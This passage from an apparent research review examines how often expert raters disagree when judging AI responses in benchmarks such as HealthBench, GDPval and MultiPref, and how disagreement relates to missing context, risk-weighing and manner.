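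The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the prompt left out information, but no more than usual when the medical question had no clear answer. This fits Rater B's remark about imagining different patients. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary annotators disagreed over underspecified prompts.

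The criteria could explain part of this difference. Judging whether a response asked for the right missing details is harder than judging whether it mentioned an emergency number, and the comparison does not appear to adjust for this. Differences between criteria account for 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method, while the uncertainty labels account for only about 3.4%. The result for medical uncertainty also needs careful interpretation, because two physicians can agree that a response admitted the evidence was unclear and still disagree about what the patient should do.

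HealthBench also allows a rough comparison of disagreement over facts and over judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the wording of each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (a matter of what is appropriate). Physicians disagreed somewhat more when the wording was more normative, but wording type and two measures of length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement on emergency referrals was 25.8%, slightly above average, which mildly supports the idea that experts disagree more when the stakes are high.

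### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to preference data, because its experts chose between two pieces of work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, including some in law, nursing and finance. Professionals in the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average. They agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

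When one rater called a tie and another had a preference, Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement. Nakano and colleagues did the same for WebGPT, whose annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison and agreed 73% of the time. Professional experience and an extra hour therefore did not raise agreement above the usual level. However, the two sets of pairs are very different, and GDPval's experts agreed more on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

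Unclear requests are probably not the main cause of disagreement, since experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. The experts judged structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy, and a single choice doesn't reveal which of these they disagreed on. Patwardhan and colleagues used the experts' detailed written justifications to find out why models lost. The most common reason was that the models had not followed instructions. Comparing the justifications on split votes would show whether one expert had caught an error that the other missed, or both had seen it but disagreed about how much it mattered. The 70.8% figure combines all occupations, so it can't show whether lawyers agree about legal work more often than finance professionals agree about theirs.

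### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

MultiPref allows the most direct comparison between experts and crowdworkers, because two of each judged every pair. According to *ResponseRank*, the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, including pairs where one chose a response and the other called a tie. It doesn't give the same rate for crowdworkers, but other figures in the paper limit the range it could fall in.

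The two experts agreed with each other on 49.9% of pairs, and the crowdworkers also agreed with each other on 27.6% of all pairs. Crowdworkers therefore agreed on about 55% of the pairs on which the experts did (27.6/49.9). They probably agreed less often on the pairs that divided the experts, so their overall rate was most likely between 28% and 55%, which ranges from well below the experts' rate to slightly above it.

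If experts caught errors that crowdworkers missed, both experts would choose one response and both crowdworkers the other. This was rare in the same MultiPref data, occurring on 9.2% of the pairs where each group agreed internally, or about 265 of the dataset's 10,461 pairs. Zhang and colleagues count about 4,080 pairs with diverging preferences, so the two experts jointly opposed the two crowdworkers in at most about 6% of those disputes, and at least one group was divided in the rest.

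Even the 265 pairs may not reflect expertise. If four people from a single population split two against two, the two labelled "expert" would be on the same side a third of the time by chance. A researcher could count all the two-to-two splits in MultiPref and check whether both experts oppose both crowdworkers in more than a third of them. *Whose Gold?* also compares two groups of qualified people, the makers of the MT-Bench test and the experts they recruited. When each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

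### Separating facts, risks and manner

None of these panels fully isolates one kind of disagreement about advice:

| Panel | Facts | Weighing of risks | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Scored separately, as correctness | Not asked directly; harm scores mix it with prediction | Scored separately, as empathy and active listening |
| Li and colleagues | Scored separately, as factual consistency | Only through a yes-or-no question about medical advice | Scored separately, as empathy |
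| HealthBench | Only through the wording of criteria | Partly, through criteria such as emergency referral | Mixed with other qualities |
| GDPval | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| MultiPref | Scored separately, as truthfulness | Partly, through harmlessness | Not separated |

In both mental health panels, experts agreed no more about facts than about manner. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation was 0.204 for both correctness and empathy, and in CounselBench alpha was lower for factual consistency (0.75) than for empathy (0.83). During Li and colleagues' pilot studies, experts sometimes said they were unsure about facts and medical advice but never about the other qualities. These comparisons don't prove that facts are as contested as manner, because most answers scored well on facts and a narrow range of scores lowers the coefficients. A rater's separate scores can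 also reflect one overall impression. Rater B's ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, although a warm response can easily lack a disclaimer.

Researchers could isolate manner by giving experts two responses with the same recommendation, one blunt and one gentle. They could isolate how experts weigh risks by stating the facts and the odds in the prompt, then asking which response is better. For example, the prompt could say that one response carries a 5% chance that the person stops seeking help and the other a 1% chance of serious harm. If experts who disagreed about the original prompt agreed when given the odds, they had been making different predictions, and if they still disagreed, they were weighing the risks differently.
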